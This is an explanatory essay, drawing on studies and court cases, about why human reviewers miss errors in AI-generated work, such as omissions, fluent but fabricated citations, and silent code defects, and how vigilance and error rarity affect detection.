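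When the researchers told the models not to introduce inaccuracies, the odds of a broad claim roughly doubled compared with a plain request. Output from the Claude models they tested did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in how likely it was to make broad claims.

These figures measure wording, which is an imperfect guide to error. "The drug reduces pain" counts as broader than "the drug reduced pain" even if later trials have confirmed the effect, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader claims were justified. The newest models they tested date from early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. Even among the tested models, rates differed so much that an overall rate for "AI summaries" would mean little.

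### Documents that pass through many edits

An office document may also go through an AI system many times, as people ask it to reorganise a report, convert a budget to another currency or merge two lists. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how this affects the content. To find damage without having people read thousands of documents, they used pairs of edits that cancel out. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, it merges the files back into one ledger in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result matches the original ledger, so any difference is damage.

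The researchers ran ten such round trips, or 20 edits, on documents from 52 fields of work. Three leading models of early 2026 (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4) lost 25% of the content on average, according to a similarity score designed for each type of document. They had lost only 3% to 6% after the first two edits, so someone who checked only those edits would have missed most of the loss.

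The damage was also uneven. About 80% of it came from single round trips in which the score fell by ten points or more, while other rounds were almost perfect. A reviewer who samples a few edits can therefore easily pick only good ones. The weaker models mostly deleted content, but the leading ones mostly altered it, so counting the entries in a ledger might not reveal the errors. Each session works only from the latest version, where earlier errors look the same as original content.

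The experiment is harsher than most office work. Nobody checked the document between edits, and few people ask for an edit and its reversal ten times in a row. The models had no tools in the main test, although simple tools for handling files and running code did not help the four models given them. Results also differed by field, with 17 of the 19 models handling Python code without loss. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and progress had been fast: the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 14.7% to 71.5% in 16 months. The 25% is better read as a measure of how unchecked errors build up than as the damage to expect from today's tools.

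### Why omissions are the hardest errors to find

A reviewer can find the false claims in a report by checking every sentence, but an omission does not make any sentence false. To find what is missing, she has to compare the report with something else, such as the source, a checklist or her own idea of what it ought to contain. Her own idea is weakest when she has not done the work herself. Omissions are also hard to notice because any report leaves out almost everything, usually for good reason.

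*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) provides some evidence that AI reviewers have this difficulty too. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing text and others by deleting it, and gave the papers to 11 AI review systems. The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, found 71 errors, and the worst found 30. Together the systems found 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. For example, Litvak removed one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without that statement, a reader should wonder whether the researchers tried several analyses and published the one that gave the result they wanted.

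Litvak does not report how many of the 100 errors were deletions, so seven out of seven is not conclusive. Chance alone would produce this result less than 1% of the time if 50 were deletions, but about 7% of the time if 70 were. Litvak turned to deletions because the systems found the first, simpler errors too easily, so the deletions may also be subtler than the other errors in ways unrelated to absence. An AI judge decided which errors each system had found, and Litvak checked only some of its decisions by hand. He also did not count false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, so a person would have had to sort through about 51 per paper to benefit from the 71 errors it found.

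A study of AI-drafted replies to real patient messages suggests that people may let some omissions through. Clinicians at Stanford's health system can use or discard these drafts. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had another AI system label the errors in 1,570 drafts, 132 of which clinicians had used. The drafts they used had fewer errors on average than those they discarded (0.27 per draft against 0.69), so clinicians were choosing sensibly overall. But three kinds of omission were more common in the drafts they used: failing to direct the patient to more urgent care, leaving out what to do if symptoms get worse, and not considering other possible diagnoses.

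The differences are small, at 1.1, 0.4 and 0.3 percentage points. With 132 drafts, each amounts to fewer than two messages. The study did not test whether these differences could be due to chance, and its error labels are doubtful. When a doctor reviewed 100 of the messages, only 44% of the AI's specific error labels matched the doctor's. A clinician who used a draft could also have added the missing advice before sending it. The study therefore can't establish that clinicians overlook omissions. Experiments in which doctors review drafts with planted errors test this more directly.

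In the same data, the error that fell most in the drafts clinicians used, by 8 percentage points, was an incomplete response to the patient's question. This is also an omission, but a clinician can easily find it because the patient's message is on the screen. If the patient asked two questions and the draft answers one, she can see the gap. Nothing on the screen shows her that the reply should explain when to go to hospital. Chen and colleagues make a similar point, that busy clinicians would have to go beyond replying to the message and apply a separate checklist of their own.

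This would also explain why people in the marketing study found the untested prices more easily than the missing holidays. The request mentioned a range of prices, which they could compare with the single price in the answer, but no one had mentioned holidays. Omissions are hardest to find when neither the request nor the output gives the reviewer anything to compare.

### When nobody mentions the AI

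The reviewer may not know that an AI system did the work. Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*, report a survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries, in which 61% said they had avoided revealing when they used AI and 55% said they had passed off AI-generated material as their own. Two thirds of those who use AI at work had relied on its output without evaluating it. The answers cover everything from a reworded email to a whole report, and people who have hidden their AI use at some point may not do so regularly. If people are reluctant to admit hiding it, the true figures are higher.

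Lockey and Gillespie note that colleagues may trust workers less if they are open about using AI, which gives workers a reason to keep quiet. But if they do, the next reader doesn't know what kind of error to look for. In a colleague's own analysis, she might look for a mistyped figure or a rushed final page, and take clean, well-organised text as a sign of care. An AI system produces clean text whether or not it has left out 20 complaints.

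She also loses a way to get the context back. Normally she can ask the author what happened to the complaints that were still open, and an author who worked through the spreadsheet will remember. A colleague who pasted in an AI's paragraph never knew, so he has to ask the AI system, if he still has the session, or open the spreadsheet and start the analysis again.

Disclosure alone would not solve this. Most of the marketing professionals missed the holidays, even though they knew that an AI had done the analyses and they read a warning about its mistakes with every task. If the manager knows that an AI system wrote her paragraph, she has a better reason to ask how many complaints the average covers, but she still has to think of the question.

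## Why plausible errors escape readers: the case of drafting

A plausible error looks like correct work on the surface: it may have fluent prose, a well-formed citation or running code. A reader will want to look up "a Second Circuit case from the nineties, I think", but she probably won't check a case if the memo gives its parties, volume, page, court and year in the usual order. An invented case can have all of these. Unlike an omission, a plausible error is on the page, but the reader accepts it as correct.

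### What good writing used to tell a reader

Most readers don't check everything in a document. They judge from its appearance how much care and knowledge went into it, and check more closely where it seems careless or ill-informed. This is reasonable with human work, because a person who explains a contract clearly has usually understood it, and a person who gives the page number of a judgment has usually opened it. Eugene Volokh, a law professor at UCLA, told the Los Angeles Times in *How a custody fight over an old dog* (2026) that lawyers used to expect the other side to spin and sometimes lie about the record, but that invented cases were almost unheard of. A lawyer could therefore save time, at almost no risk, by not checking whether her opponent's cases existed.

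AI text looks the same whether or not its content is right. In The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who collects court decisions about content invented by AI, said citations are easy to fake because they always have the same format, which an AI system can follow, and because no lawyer knows every past case. Training that rewards convincing answers may make the problem worse.

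A tired colleague's memo is easier to review than an AI draft because its rough passages, such as a repeated point or a reference without a year, show the reviewer where to look closely. An AI draft usually reads equally well throughout.

Suppose a manager receives 100 memos from colleagues, and 20 of them contain a serious error. Of the 80 sound memos, 72 are well written and 8 are rough. Of the 20 flawed ones, 6 are well written and 14 are rough. If she reads only the 22 rough memos closely, she can find 14 of the 20 errors but will miss the 6 in the well-written memos.

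Now suppose an AI system writes the 100 memos and makes 10 serious errors, half as many as her colleagues made. She still has time to read 22 closely, but because all the memos are equally well written, she has to pick them at random. On average she finds 2.2 of the errors and misses 7.8. More errors remain than when her colleagues wrote the memos, even though the AI made fewer. With other figures, fewer errors could remain in the AI's memos, but she still couldn't use the quality of the writing to choose which ones to read.

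### Doctors answering patients

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. According to the summary in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary-care doctors from 13 clinical sites each received 18 patient messages with AI-generated replies, which they could edit before "sending". Four of the replies contained seeded errors, which are planted to measure whether reviewers find them.

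Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four flawed drafts. One misspelled a medicine's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error. The average doctor missed the errors in two thirds of the erroneous drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. Seven to nine doctors sent each erroneous draft without changing a word.

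If at least 13 doctors missed each error and at most nine sent the draft unchanged, at least four edited each draft and left the error in. They may have softened the tone or added a greeting. A health system that treated edits as a sign of careful review would have counted these doctors as careful.

The doctors seem unlikely to have lacked the medical knowledge to catch the errors, at least for the two drafts that missed an emergency, because recognising emergencies is a basic part of a primary-care doctor's job. The draft about the child gave a coherent explanation of the symptoms, and only five doctors noticed that a more dangerous explanation also fitted. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% said the drafts were safe to use.

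The study had no comparison group of doctors who wrote the replies themselves or reviewed a colleague's drafts. It therefore can't show whether the AI drafts led to more errors than direct work would have, or whether doctors missed the errors because the wording was fluent. The sample was also small, and the patients weren't real. In real trials, clinicians seem warier. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that they used few of the AI's drafts and needed to edit nearly all of those before sending. Still, the simulation gives us reason not to assume that an edited draft has been corrected.

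### Scientists editing abstracts

In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) did compare AI text with human text. They asked 297 people with a background in computer science to edit three abstracts each, and paid a bonus if reviewers accepted the edited version. Some abstracts were the originals from published papers, and GPT-4o had written the others from extracts of the same papers. Only some participants knew whether a person or an AI had written their abstracts.

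Participants who didn't know the source changed an average of 245 characters in the AI's abstracts and 310 in the human ones. They rated the AI's abstracts as more readable (73 versus 68 out of 100) and were slightly more confident in their edited versions of them. When Hazra and colleagues controlled for readability, the effect of AI authorship on confidence fell by almost half and was no longer statistically significant. Participants seem to have felt more confident mainly because the text read well.

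The experiment did not measure how many errors people miss. The researchers planted no errors, and they had checked the extracts for accuracy before GPT-4o used them. If the AI's abstracts were easier to read, changing them less was sensible. Reviewers accepted 71% of the edited AI abstracts and 73% of the edited human ones. We can conclude that people take fluency as a reason to change less and to feel more confident. They probably also overlook more false statements for this reason, but testing that would require fluent and clumsy drafts containing the same errors.

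### Fabricated citations in court

Courts provide the best record of plausible errors outside experiments, because judges write down what went wrong. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on content an AI system made up. On 10 October 2026 the list held 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper from the same month, reports 2,203 cases in a public tracker, 1,264 of them from 2026. Nobody knows how many court filings people wrote with AI in that time, so these figures don't give an error rate.

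One case was a custody dispute between a separated couple in California over Kyra, their 16-year-old Labrador. The Los Angeles Times reports that one lawyer filed a document citing two cases that an AI system had invented. The opposing law firm did not notice and cited both in its own filings, including a draft order that the judge signed.

Looking up either case would have exposed the error at any stage, but each person who signed had a better reason than the last to think that checking was unnecessary. The lawyer who first cited the cases had the clearest duty to check them, but presumably trusted the tool. The opposing firm had the most to gain from checking, since a precedent that doesn't exist is easy to defeat, but its lawyers had probably spent their careers arguing about what cases mean, not whether they are real. By the time the order reached the judge, both sides were relying on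 the same two cases. Agreement between opponents is normally good evidence, but here they agreed only because one side had copied the other.

An appellate judge later wrote that the court and the parties must verify the citations in all orders. The ABA Journal reports that other judges have begun to blame lawyers who fail to notice an opponent's invented cases, and in at least two cases have refused them legal fees or other relief.

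It can be hard to find out who was supposed to check. In December 2025 a Pennsylvania judge interrupted a lawyer to go through the misquotations and false attributions in his side's brief, and asked who had written it. The brief named three lawyers, one of whom told reporters he had not been involved in the filings, according to WPSU's *Judges are identifying suspected AI hallucinations in Pa. court cases* (2026).

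Even when someone checks, the repair can fail. The Straits Times reports that a Louisiana lawyer wrote a brief with the chatbot Claude, and a law clerk caught several fabricated quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven more quotations that were invented or misrepresented. The lawyer treated the clerk's discovery as a list of corrections, when he should have taken it as a sign that any quotation in the brief could be false.

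In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, lawyers deleted the invented cases but kept the statements of law those cases had been cited to support. According to Vaquill AI, the court held that this corrected nothing and called it a coverup.

### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte Australia wrote a 237-page report for Australia's employment department on automated penalties in the welfare system. The department paid about 440,000 Australian dollars for the report and published it in July. The Associated Press reported in October that Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, had found up to 20 errors in it, including a made-up quotation from a federal judge and references to academic works that don't exist. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee, and a corrected version disclosed that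 the firm had used a language model.

A library catalogue search would have exposed the non-existent works, but Rudge didn't need one for the first error he noticed. The report credited a law professor at his own university with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. To most other readers, the reference would have looked like evidence of thorough research.

It is not publicly known why nobody at Deloitte or in the department looked up the references. But officials read a consultant's report for its findings and recommendations, and references mainly reassure them that someone has done the reading. The department could assume that Deloitte had checked the references, and a senior consultant could assume that a junior one had.

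The department said that the corrections did not change the report's substance or recommendations. If so, the report's conclusions never depended on the sources Deloitte removed. Rudge complained that the report used his colleagues' work as "tokens of legitimacy", cited without anyone having read it.

### Errors that a lookup exposes and errors that need expertise

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) sorts the false citations in real court filings into five types. The types differ in what a reviewer has to do to find them.

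| What is wrong | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Searching for the citation in a legal database |
| The name belongs to one case and the citation to another | Searching for the citation and comparing the names |
| The page number is wrong | Opening the opinion at that page |
| The quotation is not in the opinion | Searching the text of the opinion |
| The case does not support the point | Reading the opinion and understanding it |

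Liu and colleagues note in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that a database lookup exposes only the first two. Finding the other three requires the opinion. A careful assistant with no legal training could find a wrong page number or a false quotation once she has the text. To find that a case does not support the point, a reviewer has to know what the court decided, what it only mentioned in passing, and whether the facts were similar enough to matter.

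A real case cited for the wrong point is the more plausible error, because it passes the usual check. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* warns that such a case will turn up in a database search, and that a quick skim may confirm that it concerns a related area of law. A reviewer who has looked up all 30 citations in a brief and found that every case exists will feel that she has checked the brief.

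Both kinds can occur in the same document. In a Georgia murder case, a trial court issued an order refusing Hannah Payne a new trial. Folsom quotes the state's chief justice as saying that the order cited at least five cases that don't exist and at least five more that don't support the point they were cited for. If a clerk had looked up every citation and removed the fakes, the order would have looked clean but still contained at least five unsupported statements of law. Charlotin records both the prosecutor and the judge as having used AI. The Supreme Court of Georgia vacated the order in May 2026.

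Looking up a reference can also give a false result, because many invented references resemble real ones. When *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) compared the references it could not verify with an index of publications, 31% were corrupted versions of real titles and only 6% resembled nothing in the index. A hurried reader who searches for a corrupted title may find the real paper and accept the reference because the titles nearly match.

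### Whether newer models change the mix

If AI systems stop inventing sources but still misdescribe real ones, a larger share of the remaining errors will need an expert. The strongest models have almost stopped inventing sources in some tests. *NitiBench+* (2026) had 33 models answer questions about Thai law from memory and checked whether the sections they cited exist. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra invented 0.2% of the sections they cited. GLM 5.3 Flash invented 14.9%, and a version of it with further legal training still invented 11.1%. Models also vary widely in medicine, where *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found that the share of accurate references ranged from 10.2% to 98.4%, depending on the model.

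Many people use weaker models, which have improved unevenly. Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. In the early models, about 25% of case citations had an error that a lookup would reveal. That rate fell to 1.23% with a model from mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, from late 2025. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, so reviewers have more to look up and are less likely to recognise a case.

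*ResearchMath-14K* (2026) found a similar increase in research mathematics. Without internet access, models from 2026 gave far more references than models from 2025, and more fake ones per answer. The paper tentatively suggests that developers train newer models to search for and cite sources, and that the models keep citing when they cannot search.

There is less evidence about misdescribed sources. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports the company LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 errors in court documents. Invented cases made up 53% of the errors, misdescribed real cases 26%, and false quotations 20%. The true share of misdescribed cases is probably higher, because judges and opponents find invented cases much more easily. A Bloomberg Law commentary, *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* (2026), already treats the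 growing number of polished filings that cite real cases but contain no genuine legal analysis as the main concern. This is one commentator's impression and is not based on a count.

Among the newer models, at least the strongest ones, a larger share of errors therefore probably takes expertise to find, mainly because these models make fewer errors of the other kind. None of these studies tracked both kinds of error across model generations, so the size of the shift is unknown. A reviewer would face fewer errors in total, but her quickest check would miss a larger share of them.

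### Whether readers will learn to distrust fluency

People trusted good writing because it used to be a good sign, and learning that it no longer is may not be enough to stop them. In 2023, when the first lawyer was caught citing invented cases, the programmer Simon Willison thought the publicity would keep other lawyers and professionals from making the same mistake. Willison (2025) calls that assumption naive.

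Lawyers have had more warning than almost any other profession. Yet by Vaquill AI's count, the number of American cases in the database that involve a lawyer rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in 2026 up to early October. Publicity has not ended the problem, but many more lawyers use AI now, so the average user may still have become more careful.

Knowing how the technology works doesn't seem to be enough either. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites Ansari's study of 100 fabricated citations in 53 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI research conference. Two thirds of the citations were complete inventions, which a search would have exposed. The conference publishes thousands of papers, so most of its authors avoided this, but few groups have probably heard more about the risk.

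The results of the abstract-editing experiment are more mixed. Familiarity with AI tools and trust in them made little difference to how much people edited. But participants with doctorates, unlike participants overall, changed the AI's abstracts more than the human ones, even though nobody had told them which was which. Hazra and colleagues suggest that experienced writers recognise the habits of AI prose, while beginners mistake its fluency for quality. Participants who knew that an abstract came from an AI system did not edit it more than those who did not know. Knowing the source may have led to better edits, since reviewers accepted their versions somewhat more often (77%, compared with 71%), but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

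A reader who no longer trusts fluency still has to decide where to look. The manager with 100 well-written memos may know that good writing proves nothing, but if she has time to read only 22 of them closely, she will still find 2.2 errors on average. Distrust helps her only if it leads her to check more. She can realistically do that for citations by looking up every one, however convincing it seems. Claims that only an expert can judge are much harder to check, because she would have to read the sources herself.

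Distrust also hurts people who write well. Some recruiters whom Surati and colleagues interviewed no longer trust polished applications, so an applicant who spent a weekend on her cover letter gets no credit for it from them.

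## Staying alert when most of the output is right

A reviewer can miss an error because she lacks the knowledge to see it or because she doesn't look closely enough. More attention helps only in the second case. A manager who knows no contract law may read a faulty clause five times without seeing the problem. A contract lawyer who skims the same clause late in the afternoon may miss a fault she would have spotted that morning.

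A second reading can help tell these failures apart. Psychologists study lapses with visual search tasks, in which people look for a target among other objects. *Errors in visual search* suggests that when people miss a clearly visible target, the miss is almost entirely random, so the same person might well find the target on another try. They miss faint targets more consistently. Rereading should therefore catch many of the errors a reviewer missed through inattention, but far fewer of those the reviewer doesn't know how to recognize.

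Lapses in attention will probably become a bigger part of the problem as AI systems improve, because a reviewer who found nothing wrong in the last thirty reports has little reason to look hard at the next one.

### Watching for something rare

Research on lapses of attention began in the Second World War with British airborne radar observers searching for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay. The observers were well trained and motivated, but they missed more submarines the longer they watched their screens. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to study the problem. He had people watch a clock-like dial whose pointer moved in single steps, and report the occasional double step. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first 30 minutes and then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. Many later experiments found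 the same pattern, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

The decrement may be weaker in office work, where an error stays on the page, unlike Mackworth's double step, which was over in a moment. The National Academies chapter also describes experiments with much more complex displays, in which performance hardly declined over several hours, although observers missed signals throughout. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) cites research suggesting that the decrement may not occur when professionals read mammograms in a clinic, where finding a cancer matters to them.

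The rarity of errors is probably the more serious problem. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people search for targets in images a little like airport baggage scans. When half the images contained a target, people missed 7% of the targets. When only 1% did, they missed 30%, a pattern called the low-prevalence effect. Kunar and colleagues describe a common explanation, which is that when targets are rare, people give up each search sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a target.

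Some of these misses are slips that people can correct. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) describes an experiment in which 20 people looked for a tool that appeared in 2% of images. Those who could not change an answer missed 31% of the tools, while those who could take back their previous answer missed only 10%, because they had often noticed the tool just as they pressed the key for "absent". An office reviewer can usually reopen a memo she has just approved, so she should avoid some of these misses, though an error in a long memo is rarely as quick to spot as a hammer among toys and fruit.

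Experts who work slowly also miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, describes a study in which he and his colleagues added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to a hospital's normal workload over many months. Radiologists also read the same images in a test session, where half the cases were cancers. They missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. The session differed from the clinic in other ways, including that the radiologists knew they were being tested, but the difference in miss rates is in the same direction as in the laboratory results.

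Reviewers also seem more likely to miss the rarer kinds of error. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who corrects clumsy sentences every day may therefore still miss an invented quotation if she sees only one a year.

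### Spreadsheets made by people

People also miss many errors in human work, even when finding errors is their whole task. In 1999, Raymond Panko ran an experiment applying code inspection to spreadsheets. In this software engineering method, a team goes through a program line by line. *Thinking is Bad* (2008) reports that individuals catch only 50% to 60% of errors, while teams inspecting spreadsheets can reach 80%. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) reports that one person inspecting commercial software catches even fewer, 20% to 40%.

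These inspectors were probably failing in both ways. If three people working independently each had a 55% chance of catching any given error, together they would catch 91% of the errors (1 − 0.45³). *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) reports that Panko's teams of three caught only about 80%. Team members don't work independently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that some errors are hard for everyone to see. The other errors that individuals missed seem more like lapses, which a colleague can correct.

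Inspection is also tiring. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* reports that people find far fewer errors when sessions run long, and recommends inspecting no more than about 100 lines of code an hour. So error detection does decline over time in some desk work, though it is doubtful that it does in reading mammograms. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) attributes spreadsheet errors to the limits of human cognition rather than sloppiness, and adds that ordinary care does not reduce them to an acceptable level.

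A reviewer who finds half the errors in a spreadsheet made by an AI system is doing about as well as people have done when checking their colleagues' spreadsheets.

### Code that passes its checks

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment on how people review an AI agent's code. Each of 36 participants completed six short programming tasks in Python. In each task, the agent wrote one function, for example to add up each member's charges. Participants could read and edit the code, try it on their own examples and question the agent. They had to run automatic checks before handing in the work, and were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

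Dissanayake and colleagues controlled what the agent delivered. Two of each person's six programs were correct. Two failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem. The other two contained a silent defect, an error that the checks didn't catch. In the billing task, for example, the faulty program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could discover this by reading the code, or by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing that the total wasn't zero. Rerunning the example that came with the task would not necessarily reveal it.

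Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a usable outcome. When they missed a defect, they rated their confidence in the finished program at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases with a valid rating (34 of 43). They were almost equally confident when they had fixed the defect.

They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into the repair, so we can't conclude that five more minutes would have helped them catch the defects they missed.

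Few of the people who missed a defect had simply accepted the code. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory step. In 23 cases the checks were generic, such as rerunning an old example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 cases participants looked for problems that this particular task might cause, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that exposed the defect. In five of those 35 cases they didn't understand the evidence, and in four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. Constant typing was a poor sign of careful review. Participants who fixed a defect spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it.

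How thoroughly participants thought they had checked was a more useful signal than how confident they felt. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking almost a point higher, out of five, for the one they caught. A reviewer may therefore learn more by asking herself whether she checked a document less carefully than usual than whether she feels sure about it.

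Knowledge mattered as well as attention. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The tasks also varied widely in difficulty. Nine of 12 people fixed the billing program, but only one fixed a timetable program that wrongly merged back-to-back classes because of an extra character in a comparison.

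### What wakes a reviewer up

Dissanayake and colleagues also tested whether a visible failure makes people more careful with the next program. When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When one correct program came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11 (9%). A failure may make reviewers more alert, and a single success may undo that effect, but these results don't establish either.

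The evidence for this is thin. The 9% comes from six people, and the difference between the two groups is barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). Across all orders of the tasks, participants did about equally well whether the silent defect came before or after the visible failure (39% and 40% according to the paper, although its counts for the two groups that saw the failure first add up to 13 out of 35, or 37%). Everyone had already seen a visible failure by the second round of three tasks, which makes the comparison even harder to interpret.

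The improvement between rounds is more encouraging. Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round of three tasks. They then saw how their programs had really performed, and in the second round they fixed 51%. They did not check more often, but more of their checks suited the task, and they more often recognised a defect when the evidence showed one. One participant, who had expected to have done well on all three tasks but failed one, reported checking more thoroughly afterwards. Practice may explain part of the gain, because no group continued without seeing its results.

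The participants were 19 to 35 years old and mostly intermediate programmers, and nothing depended on their code. One said the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't seem to deserve much effort. Professional developers, who also take shortcuts in review, might do better on code they know well or worse on a much larger program.

Four of the six programs were also wrong when the agent delivered them, so the experiment shows how people review a very unreliable agent. It did not test what happens when 98 programs in 100 are correct. If the low-prevalence effect applies to code as well as images, people would then catch a smaller share of the silent defects than they did in this experiment.

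### Confidence in the AI and critical thinking

A survey by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues, presented at the 2025 CHI conference, covers a much wider range of office work. They asked 319 knowledge workers about their use of generative AI and collected 936 examples of real tasks. According to the summary in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking* (Akgun and Toker, 2026), people reported less critical thinking when they were confident that the AI could do the task, and more when they were confident that they could do it themselves or evaluate the AI's output. Their general trust in AI did not significantly predict the critical thinking they reported.

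So it matters what a person is confident about. An accountant who believes she could prepare the accounts herself is more likely to report thinking critically about the AI's version than one who believes the AI is good at accounts. Lee and colleagues also found that the kind of thinking had changed. *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026) describes a shift from producing material towards verifying information, fitting the AI's responses together and overseeing the task.

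The survey relies on people's accounts of their own thinking, and nobody counted the errors they missed. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* were highly confident about defective code, so people's reports about their own work need some caution. The survey also can't show that confidence in the AI causes people to think less, because they may be confident about tasks the AI does well, and those tasks may need less thought. *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (2025), which reports on a workshop at the same conference, leaves to further research which features of an AI's output affect critical thinking.

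### When worse reviewers get better results

If better AI makes people less attentive, the final work may still improve. The share of outputs that leave review with an error is

errors that get through = error rate × (1 − detection rate)

A more accurate AI system can reduce the number of faulty reports that reach clients even if the reviewer becomes less alert. Suppose a system makes an error in 10% of its reports, and a reviewer catches and repairs 70% of these errors. Then 10% × 30% = 3% of the reports go out with an error. If a better system makes errors in 2% of its reports, and the same reviewer catches only 40% of them because she now sees so few, then 2% × 60% = 1.2% of the reports go out with an error, which is less than half the earlier rate.

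| | Reports | Errors made | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker AI, alert reviewer | 1,000 | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Better AI, less alert reviewer | 1,000 | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Better AI, no review at all | 1,000 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Better AI, less alert reviewer, more work | 3,000 | 60 | 24 | 36 |

With the better system, she could stop reading altogether and still let through fewer errors than before. If the error rate had fallen only to 5%, she would have to catch at least 40% of the errors to avoid letting through more than before.

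The detection rates in this example are invented, but the experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner follows the same pattern. If half of 1,000 images contain a target, people who miss 7% of the targets overlook 35. If only 1% of the images contain one, people who miss 30% of the targets overlook three.

The advantage disappears if the volume of work grows enough. In the example, the share of faulty reports falls by a factor of 2.5, so an office that produces more than 2.5 times as many reports will send out more faulty ones than before. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes an experiment in which people searched either 40 bags or 1,000 for the same 20 guns and knives. They missed about 20% of the weapons (about four) among the 40 bags and about 40% (about eight) among the 1,000. If an AI system becomes 25 times more reliable and the office produces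 25 times as much, the number of errors stays the same, but reviewers may miss twice as many.

The results can also get worse if the remaining errors are more harmful. The formula counts a misspelled medicine and an overlooked blood clot as one error each. If the better AI has stopped misspelling medicines but still overlooks blood clots, the 12 errors that get through may do more harm than the earlier 30. This happens if they are on average more than 2.5 times as harmful. Such a shift is plausible, since the mix of citation errors is probably also changing as models improve.

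The formula also leaves out errors that reviewers introduce, and a reviewer has more chances to make a correct figure wrong when nearly all the figures are correct.

### Whether it is irrational to stop looking

Lapses in attention can be a sensible way to save effort. Suppose each review in the example takes 15 minutes, so that 1,000 reviews take 250 hours. With the weaker AI, the reviewer catches 70 errors, or one for every 3.6 hours of reading. With the better AI, she catches eight, or one for every 31 hours. Spending 31 hours is worthwhile to catch an overlooked blood clot, but almost never to remove a wrong date from an internal memo.

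People already reason roughly this way. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, who said they checked less when a task was unimportant, when they were short of time, or when the system had been doing well. One said they would not use the AI's output directly for a high-priority task.

Wolfe compares searchers to berry pickers, who do best if they leave a bush once it yields less than the average for the field, rather than trying to find every berry. The vigilance decrement, the decline in detection over a long session, may also be partly reasonable. According to the National Academies chapter, observers often see as well at the end of a session as at the start but have become less willing to report a signal, perhaps because they have learned how rare signals are.

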